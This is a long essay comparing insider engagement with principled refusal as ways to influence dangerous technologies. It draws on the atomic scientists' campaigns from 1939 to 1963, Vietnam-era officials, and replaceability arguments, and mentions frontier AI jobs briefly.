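# Insider engagement versus principled refusal as strategies for shaping dangerous technologies

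## What the choice is and how influence can be judged

Insider engagement and principled refusal are two strategies for people who think a technology is dangerous and want to influence what becomes of it. Insider engagement means trying to shape the technology while working for or advising those who build or govern it. Principled refusal means declining or leaving such work because one judges that taking part is wrong or harmful. People with no role in the work can also form an outsider movement by organising public pressure against it. Physicists faced this choice over the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and biologists faced it later over germ weapons. People with offers of work from frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, are arguing about it now.

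In practice, positions range between full engagement and outright refusal. An employee sees decisions while they are still open, but answers to the people who make them. An adviser keeps a career elsewhere and can speak more freely, though the sponsor can ignore the advice. A partial insider, such as an evaluator from an independent institute who works inside a company, has some of an employee's access without being one. A silent refuser turns the work down or leaves without giving a public reason, while a public resigner leaves and explains why. An outside campaigner has no access to lose and therefore little inside information. One person can hold several of these positions over a lifetime, and the order matters, since only someone who has held a post can resign from it.

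### Leaving, speaking up and keeping quiet

The usual vocabulary for these positions comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two responses to a firm, organisation or country that is going wrong. Exit is leaving, and voice is speaking up to repair the fault. Loyalty inclines people to try voice before exit. Exit and voice can work against each other. When the people who care most about quality leave first, those who remain complain less, and the organisation can keep getting worse. Hirschman thought this had happened with Nigeria's railways and with public schools. A weapons laboratory may be in the same position if the scientists most troubled by its work quietly find jobs elsewhere.

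Silent refusal is exit alone, while a public resignation combines exit with voice. Hirschman was puzzled that Americans, whose country began with people leaving other countries, so rarely resigned from public office in protest.

James Thomson saw that reluctance firsthand while working on East Asia at the State Department and then at the White House between 1961 and 1966, as the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) described the "effectiveness" trap, the habit of staying silent now to keep influence for later. In his account, an official's main asset is a reputation for being effective, and open dissent uses it up. So the official gives way on one issue to stay useful on the next, where the same reasoning applies. Thomson saw this even in wealthy men with established fame. Resigning looked worse than open dissent because it gave up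 even a marginal chance of preventing something bad, and an American official had no seat in a parliament to return to.

Officials who did object faced a different problem, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, he became the in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues periodically asked for his views, which let him feel he had fought and let them feel they had listened, but the escalation continued. The White House also used doubters to calm the public, believing they would be best at it. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a doubter with long experience of Indochina, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title.

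This is one participant's testimony, written two years after he left and while the war was going badly. It is good evidence that officials reasoned this way, but much weaker evidence that open dissent would have achieved more. Thomson himself acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent.

Some data exist on how speaking out affects an official's later career. Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied twentieth-century resignations from American and British government in *Resignation in Protest* (1975). According to Shapiro's *Book Review* (1976) of that study, only 8.7 per cent of the American resigners protested publicly, compared with 53.8 per cent of the British. Among the Americans, 3 per cent of the protesters ever regained a post of equal or higher rank, compared with 20 per cent of those who left quietly. In Britain the protesters did slightly better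 than those who left quietly, at 45.2 per cent against 41.7. Weisband and Franck attributed the difference to Parliament, where a British minister who resigns still has a seat and a platform, which is close to Thomson's point. Shapiro doubted that much could be concluded from such figures, since they don't distinguish protesters who lost office because of the protest from those who lost it because the administration changed or because they no longer wanted to serve.

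Public exits have since become more common in Washington. Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2022) counted more than one hundred principled resignations by federal officials in the first Trump administration. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, listed 72 officials who resigned publicly in the first months of the second Trump administration. Neither source reports how many officials left quietly, so neither count can be compared with the 8.7 per cent.

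### "Someone else will do it"

The most common argument for taking a troubling job concerns replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one refused. It depends on counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, the doctor's contribution is one life a week. Harm is calculated the same way, so an engineer at a petrochemical company increases the world's emissions only by the amount they cause beyond what their replacement would have caused.

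In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams had already tested this reasoning with the case of George, a new doctor of chemistry in poor health, with small children and a wife whose job is straining the family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical warfare, but the older man answers that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the post will otherwise go to a man without George's scruples, who will probably push the research harder. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on well-being, has to say that George should obviously accept.

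Williams thought this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. He argued that integrity depends on that responsibility. George would be making the weapons himself if he took the post. If he declines and the zealous colleague takes it, the resulting research is the colleague's doing, even though George could have prevented it. Williams allowed that consequences can outweigh this responsibility. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them, and Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But he thought the utilitarian's questions were not enough to settle either case.

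MacAskill accepts Williams's point about George but tries to limit its scope. He argues that if a climate campaigner shuns the petrochemical industry because of the damage it does, and could reduce that damage by working there, she misunderstands her own commitment when she refuses the job. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his work at a capitalist firm but kept doing it to pay for Karl Marx's research. This reply works against someone who objects to an outcome, but it does little to answer someone who objects to the act of making poison gas, as many refusers have.

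A more practical weakness is that people overestimate how replaceable they are. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once used the argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs, but apologised for the simple version in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). An employer that loses its first choice may leave the post empty or hire someone noticeably worse. Even if half of a great harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a great harm. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* adds that some firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, hire every qualified person they can find, so someone who joins displaces nobody. Replaceability therefore has to be checked for each employer, and 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you.

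### A worked example

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Let *p* be the extra chance of changing an important decision, compared with one's replacement, and *b* the worth of that change. Let *h* be the harm done by the work, and *r* replaceability, from 0 (nobody else would do it) to 1 (someone else would do all of it). Let *s* be the value of refusing publicly. Joining brings an expected gain of *p·b*. It also adds harm, but only the part that would not have occurred anyway, which is (1 − *r*)·*h*. Joining therefore beats refusing when

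*p·b* − (1 − *r*)·*h* > *s*

If *p* = 0.02, *b* = 100, *h* = 10 and *s* = 0, the expected gain from joining is 0.02 × 100 = 2. When *r* is 0.9, the added harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so joining is better. When *r* is 0.7, the added harm is 3, so refusing is better. The gain and harm are equal at *r* = 0.8, which few applicants could tell apart from 0.7 or 0.9. The result is also sensitive to *p*. At *r* = 0.9, halving *p* to 0.01 makes the gain and harm equal, and a person who wants the job has an incentive to overestimate *p*. Joining and refusing would also be equal at *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.02 if a public refusal were worth 1 (*s* = 1).

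The inequality assumes that the replacement would do the same amount of harm, but George's replacement would do more. If George's work does harm of 10 and his rival's would do 15, then at *r* = 0.9 the harm George adds is 10 − 13.5, or −3.5, so taking the job appears to reduce harm even if he never changes any decisions. Williams's objection applies fully here, because the calculation gives no weight to who does the work.

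The quantities are also not independent. Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because demand for them exceeded supply. Such scarcity lowers *r*, which counts against joining, but it also raises *p* by making a threat to leave more damaging to the employer. Moreover, *r* describes one person acting alone, and a laboratory that can easily replace any one chemist may be unable to replace forty who refuse together.

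The largest omission is probably that people change once inside. Thomson observed that officials acquire a stake in each decision they help to make, until changing their minds would mean repudiating a chain of earlier decisions. This stake grows with seniority, as influence does, so people may never reach the *p* they estimated on joining. Thomson retold a story in which Henry Stimson, the former Secretary of War, was asked how to bring peace to the world. Stimson is said to have recommended bringing a few able men who believed in peace to Washington, working them until they stopped believing in it, and then replacing them with a new group. MacAskill takes a similar danger seriously for idealists in lucrative careers, and suggests that they declare their intentions publicly so that abandoning them would be embarrassing.

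Departures also change the organisation left behind. *Quitting in Protest* presents a formal model of civil servants under presidents who impose policy from the White House. In the model, moderates are the most likely to quit, while more extreme officials wait for a president they prefer. As the presidency alternates between opposed extremes, agencies lose their policy-minded moderates. The model is theoretical, but it makes Hirschman's worry more specific by showing how a resignation may be right for the person who resigns and still leave worse people in charge.

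### Judging past cases

Asking the same four questions about every historical case can give rough values for some of these letters. What did the people involved ask for? What did the government or company decide? What would have happened anyway? How long did the result last? The original demand matters because campaigns tend to claim that whatever they got was what they wanted. Duration matters because a successor can reverse a decision within a few years, after histories have recorded it as a victory.

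Famous successes are a poor guide to the third question because people remember campaigns that preceded a treaty and forget similar ones that achieved nothing. This selection bias also affects arguments for joining. MacAskill's main example of honourable work inside an evil system is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Schindler is famous because hardly anyone did this, so his case is weak evidence of what usually happens to people who take such posts with good intentions. Insiders' successes can also be undercounted, since an adviser who talks a minister out of a bad idea may leave no trace.

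An example in Shapiro's review shows how fame distorts who gets credit. In 1973 Elliot Richardson and William Ruckelshaus, the two most senior officials at the Justice Department, resigned when President Nixon wanted them to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox and stayed. The resigners became the heroes of the affair, and Shapiro agrees that they helped to force the release of the White House tapes and the appointment of a new prosecutor. But Bork kept the prosecution staff at work and appointed Cox's successor. The outcome required both the public resignations and an official who stayed, and a study of resignations alone would miss Bork's part.

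Nobody can rerun a decade without its protesters or advisers, so an answer to the third question has to rest largely on whether one can trace a path from them to the decision. For experts, that path often runs through an epistemic community. The standard definition, from Haas (1992) in *Introduction*, is a network of experts with recognised competence in a field who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a policy problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Governments turn to such networks when a problem is technical and its consequences uncertain, and the networks can then shape what governments take their own interests to be. Haas also stresses that how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power, and that in one case in the same collection experts could agree only in areas outside the political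 dispute.

Protest has more routes. *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's 1991 dissertation, compared the movement against nuclear testing under Eisenhower and Kennedy with the campaigns of the Reagan years. It identified four mechanisms:

- Activism combines with wider public opinion to create electoral pressure.
- It enters debates among elites, where it can break the consensus behind a president's policy or change the winning coalition in Congress.
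- It generates ideas that some officials find useful in struggles inside the executive branch.
- It interacts with the public diplomacy of foreign governments, in these cases especially the Soviet Union's.

Knopf found some effect in every case, though by different mechanisms. But a large movement already existed in all of these cases, which is the selection problem again. His later work partly addresses this problem. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, statistically analyzed American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek them. Knopf says in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that he had been active in the nuclear freeze movement, but he credits protest with only limited influence. It could put arms control, and sometimes a particular proposal,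 on the agenda, and it could help a willing president get a treaty through the Senate. It had little influence over the details once serious negotiations had begun.

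## The atomic scientists, 1939 to 1954

The scientists who worked on the atomic bomb took almost every position between full engagement and refusal. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, first tried to keep the science secret, then helped to interest the American government in a bomb, and finally tried to stop the government from using it on Japan.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

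In 1933 Szilard realised that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron could make a nucleus give off two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among trusted colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

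The discovery of fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, made the danger concrete in January 1939. Szilard, by then in New York, sent word to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University that the work should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

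The historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what followed. In March the Columbia physicists found that fission does release neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. The plan also needed the support of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published a first result. Joliot cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. His team doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and as far as they knew only two refugees were behind it. They also feared losing priority, and with it funds for nuclear power. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

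A second attempt at secrecy worked in 1940, when Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs and the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The American government had declined to impose censorship. Weart thought withholding the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly rejected graphite, a form of carbon, for their reactors and turned to scarce heavy water. More recent work gives secrecy less credit. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that the Americans came close to ruling out graphite too. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, his efforts probably slowed the German project, but it was far behind for unrelated reasons.

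Szilard was meanwhile pressing his own side to move faster. He drafted the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 and then did very little. In February 1940 Szilard sent a journal a paper explaining how to make a reactor work, asked the editor to delay publication, and had Einstein tell the White House that the paper would appear unless someone stopped it. The threat led to another meeting, but MIRI finds that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Much of the impetus came from British work showing that a bomb was feasible. Einstein's famous letter may therefore have made little difference.

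### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the bomb project because he feared that Germany would get there first. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 memoir, he describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words, but he was shocked to hear this about an ally whose soldiers were dying in their thousands every day. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave.

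Security officers then accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless. But the chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story about Rotblat's wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

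The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. His departure had no visible effect, and Los Alamos tested a bomb less than seven months later. The project could easily do without one physicist, and because he had to keep silent, his colleagues did not learn of his example. It might have interested them, since he said many had joined mainly because of Germany. Some told him they stayed because they were curious whether the calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples at all. These are one man's recollections after forty years, but the first group's reasoning resembles the effectiveness trap, because they put off objecting until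 it could no longer affect whether the bomb was built.

Rotblat himself switched to medical physics and later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons.

### The appeals of 1945

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he urged the science administrator Vannevar Bush to speed up the work, arguing that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public would not grasp its power or make the sacrifices peace required. By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he was seeking international control instead. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to President Truman.

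On 1 June the Interim Committee, a group of mostly civilian advisers under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the news reached the project's Chicago laboratory, where Szilard worked, the physicist James Franck formed a committee to respond.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued mainly from strategy. Secrecy could protect the American lead in nuclear weapons for only a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. A larger stockpile would not make American cities safe from a surprise attack. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and a country that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it on a city would struggle to win the trust an agreement needed. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on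 a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They did not rule out using it on Japan later if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought it might be better to postpone even the demonstration to delay the start of an arms race.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, had attached a note complaining that the committee ignored the lives the bomb might save. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) casts doubt on whether Stimson ever saw the document. He was at least sent a summary, which his assistant George Harrison wrote on 26 June and Burr (2005) includes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified records. But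 the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its recommendation five days earlier. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

Four scientists advised the Interim Committee from inside, as members of its scientific panel. They were Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed about a demonstration. But they could think of none likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems, although they had just given advice on a military question.

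The panel endorsed the Interim Committee's earlier decision on using the bomb, so its endorsement probably changed little. Its more distinctive advice was to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used and invite their suggestions for cooperation. The committee did recommend telling Stalin, but when the Allied leaders met at Potsdam in July, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

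Szilard tried once more, with a petition to Truman. The first version, dated 3 July, asked him to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. In a covering letter, Szilard admitted that it might have little influence, but he wanted scientists to put their moral opposition on record. He then softened the text to attract more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this version, and colleagues at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee gathered 67 more signatures. Teller was supposed to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, telling him that scientists knew too little about politics to apply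 that kind of pressure.

Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Compton to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's office filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Groves had already written to Szilard's former employer at Oxford on 4 July, looking for evidence to use against him. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation. Few of the signers kept working in the weapons industry. Some could not get clearance, and others still objected to the work.

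### Refusing and lobbying in public

Hiroshima ended much of the secrecy that had kept these arguments inside the project. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published a letter by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on anti-aircraft fire control during the war. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a wartime report that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, arguing that such missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He said he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

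Wiener accepted the replaceability argument, acknowledging that the company could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, but he refused anyway. Missile development continued without him. Other scientists could read his reasons, unlike Rotblat's, and decide whether to follow him, but there was no wider withdrawal from military research.

Other scientists turned to Congress. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to help run atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it, but many younger project scientists thought it would keep the military in control. They formed associations at the main laboratories, joined them in a national federation and went to Washington to brief legislators and journalists. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and on 1 August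 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the programme under a commission of five civilians.

The scientists had powerful allies, including Truman's budget office and senators who wanted their own committee to handle the subject. Truman came to favour civilian control, and some version of it might have passed without any lobbying. But the War Department had hoped to get its bill through quickly, and the scientists' protests helped to slow it down while opposition gathered. The scientists did not get everything they wanted, because after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress kept strict secrecy rules and gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee. The civilian structure has lasted, passing to the Department of Energy in the 1970s, but it never restrained the arsenal much, since the new commission's main job was making bombs.

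International control, which the Franck committee had wanted most, failed within months. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, produced in March 1946 by a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear activities. In June Bernard Baruch presented an American plan based on it to the United Nations. His plan added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of the year.

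Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews several explanations of this failure. One study attributes it to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, the explanation is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Franck and colleagues had warned that a surprise attack would make agreement harder. Nobody can say whether a demonstration would have made Stalin more willing, and Soviet bomb research had begun before Hiroshima. They predicted the arms race more accurately, estimating that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

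### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's fall

The Soviet test led Lawrence, Teller and others to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the weapon dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. This was insider engagement on the best terms available, because the committee's members were eminent scientists who had full access and gave official advice before the president had decided.

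All eight members at the meeting opposed a crash programme. No workable design existed, and making the fuel would take reactor capacity away from ordinary atomic bombs. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb could become a weapon of genocide and that the country should never build one. Fermi and Rabi also thought it evil, but suggested first inviting other nations to pledge not to develop it. Most of the commissioners also opposed the crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work to go ahead.

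Nobody on the committee resigned in protest. Oppenheimer later testified that Secretary of State Dean Acheson had asked that he and fellow member James Conant not resign or make public statements. Fermi helped with calculations for the weapon that summer. A new design in 1951 removed most of the technical objections, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The committee's advice had delayed the decision by about three months.

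The government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. After a hearing the following spring, a review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring it. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one in June 1954. His advice on the hydrogen bomb was among the charges, and the board called his conduct on it disturbing. The commissioners, however, based their decision on his character and his past communist associations. He had admitted lying to security officers during the war. The enemies he made through his advice found grounds in his past to remove him. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision.

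### Did they come too late?

One explanation for these defeats is that the scientists spoke up too late, and the dates in 1945 lend it some support. Groves told Truman in April that Japan had always been the expected target, and the Interim Committee made its recommendation before Franck's group wrote its report. Burr notes that historians disagree about how much was left for Truman to decide. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice. Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one not to override existing plans. If Bernstein and Norris are right, the scientists were asking a new president to halt plans that were already under way.

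Yet getting the petition to Truman in time would probably not have helped. Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, had urged him in a June memorandum to reassure Japan that it could keep its emperor, and Stimson favoured a similar promise, but Truman left it out of the surrender terms the Allies published at Potsdam on 26 July. When Japan's government dismissed those terms, he could have claimed that the petition's main condition had been met. Stimson did persuade Truman in July to take Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list, but he was a cabinet member asking him to spare one city, and the bombing went ahead elsewhere.

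Earlier appeals also failed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb existed, and both rejected the idea. That September, Bush and Conant warned Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly could not last. The 1949 committee's failure is the strongest evidence against the timing explanation, since the committee gave its advice before the decision and was still overruled. The scientists who succeeded in 1946 also acted before the decision was made, but they were lobbying a divided Congress and were not asking the government to give up a weapon it wanted.

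Nobody organised opposition to bombing Japan early, so none of this proves that it was always hopeless. Szilard was still arguing for the bomb's use at the start of 1944. By the end of that year the German threat had gone and Los Alamos still had months of work to do. Rotblat left alone, but a large group leaving together might have delayed the bomb.

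## The campaign against nuclear testing, 1955 to 1963

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand Hiroshima bombs and nearly twice what its designers expected. Fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air, came down on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified records, includes a military analysis from May 1954 which found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger human life.

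Earlier warnings about the bomb had concerned a future war, but fallout was already coming down, and scientists could measure it. Strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, passed from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, though its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Joseph Rotblat, by then working in medical physics, calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) says that press coverage of his findings added to public anger. A 2001 government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than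 11,000 American deaths.

Government advisers, a private network of scientists and a mass movement all worked to end the tests, and some people belonged to more than one of these groups.

### Advisers and the problem of detection

President Eisenhower was interested in halting nuclear tests from early on, partly for the sake of the country's image. In May 1954 he complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials believed that testing kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

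The balance inside the government shifted after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Eisenhower brought into the White House a group of leading scientists who gave him technical advice from outside the weapons laboratories. One of them, Hans Bethe, had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In March 1958 a working group he led reported that a test ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon. The group also thought monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could catch most cheating, though small underground tests would be hard to detect. These advisers were arms-control technocrats, meaning scientists and strategists who advised governments on limiting weapons without rejecting deterrence through the threat of nuclear retaliation. They presented a ban as good for American security, without asking Eisenhower to accept that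 the weapons were wrong.

At the end of that month the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests, putting pressure on Washington to respond. The two governments and Britain agreed to send experts to Geneva to study how to detect tests. Over the summer the experts examined methods of sampling the air for debris and picking up the sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals from an explosion. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit to the site. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. That autumn all three powers began a moratorium, or temporary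 halt, and started negotiating a permanent ban.

The advice soon began to work against a ban. American underground tests that October produced data suggesting that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Air Force analysts also reported that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than earlier estimates implied. Their figure was much too high, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told the president that this might weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton explosion would look like one of half a kiloton. Muffling even ten kilotons would have required a cavity of about a million cubic metres.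 The physicist Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea for the government, doubted that it was practical but could not fault the theory. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

American and Soviet scientists tended to interpret the uncertain data in their own government's favour, with the Americans stressing what monitoring would miss and the Soviets insisting that it would be adequate. Access to the president had helped Bethe and his allies win the moratorium, but Teller and his allies also had that access.

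### How Pugwash worked

The Pugwash conferences started with a public statement. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto that called for an end to the arms race and to nuclear tests, and for scientists to meet. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

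The Pugwash conferences that followed were much quieter than the manifesto. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe meetings open only to people the organisers invited, often on a colleague's recommendation. They were an early case of unofficial diplomacy, in which people from rival states discuss policy without representing their governments. Ideally, participants would then pass ideas discreetly to officials at home. The British and American organisers sought out scientists with government ties, partly to counter suspicions that Pugwash was a Soviet front. The participants at Cambridge in August 1962 included William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, and Vasily Emelyanov, who had run the Soviet atomic energy committee until the year before. Pugwash was therefore closer to insider engagement than to a protest movement.

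It ran on very little money. The American group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year and usually made do with about half that (Karnofsky, 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*).

The physicist Freeman Dyson attended the Cambridge meeting and reported on it in *Pugwash 1962*. Groups of ten or fifteen met in undergraduates' sitting rooms. Dyson's group discussed how to keep the peace in a disarmed world, and for three days the talk was free and friendly. On the fourth day the Soviet members wanted an agreed statement to show their government, and the group spent the day haggling over wording. The group on nuclear disarmament, whose subject was closest to the official talks in Geneva, ended up defending official positions. Dyson's account suggests that this kind of discussion worked best on questions that governments were not yet negotiating.

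In private notes on the same meetings, the American strategist Brennan (1963) describes sketching on scrap paper a lock for nuclear weapons that only a distant headquarters could open. He handed the sketch to the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich, who put it in his pocket. Brennan was sure the idea was new to Artsimovich but could not tell whether others in Moscow already knew of it.

The proposal most often linked to the test ban concerned inspection. The biologist Matthew Meselson explained to a Harvard audience that autumn that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States and saw secrecy as a way to compensate. The participants so looked for ways to verify an agreement without exposing Soviet secrets. The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Group Speaks on Consequences* (1962) reports one suggestion, that inspectors inside a country be allowed to send home only one word, "yes" or "no".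 Another was the "black box", a sealed automatic station that would record ground tremors on Soviet soil without foreign staff.

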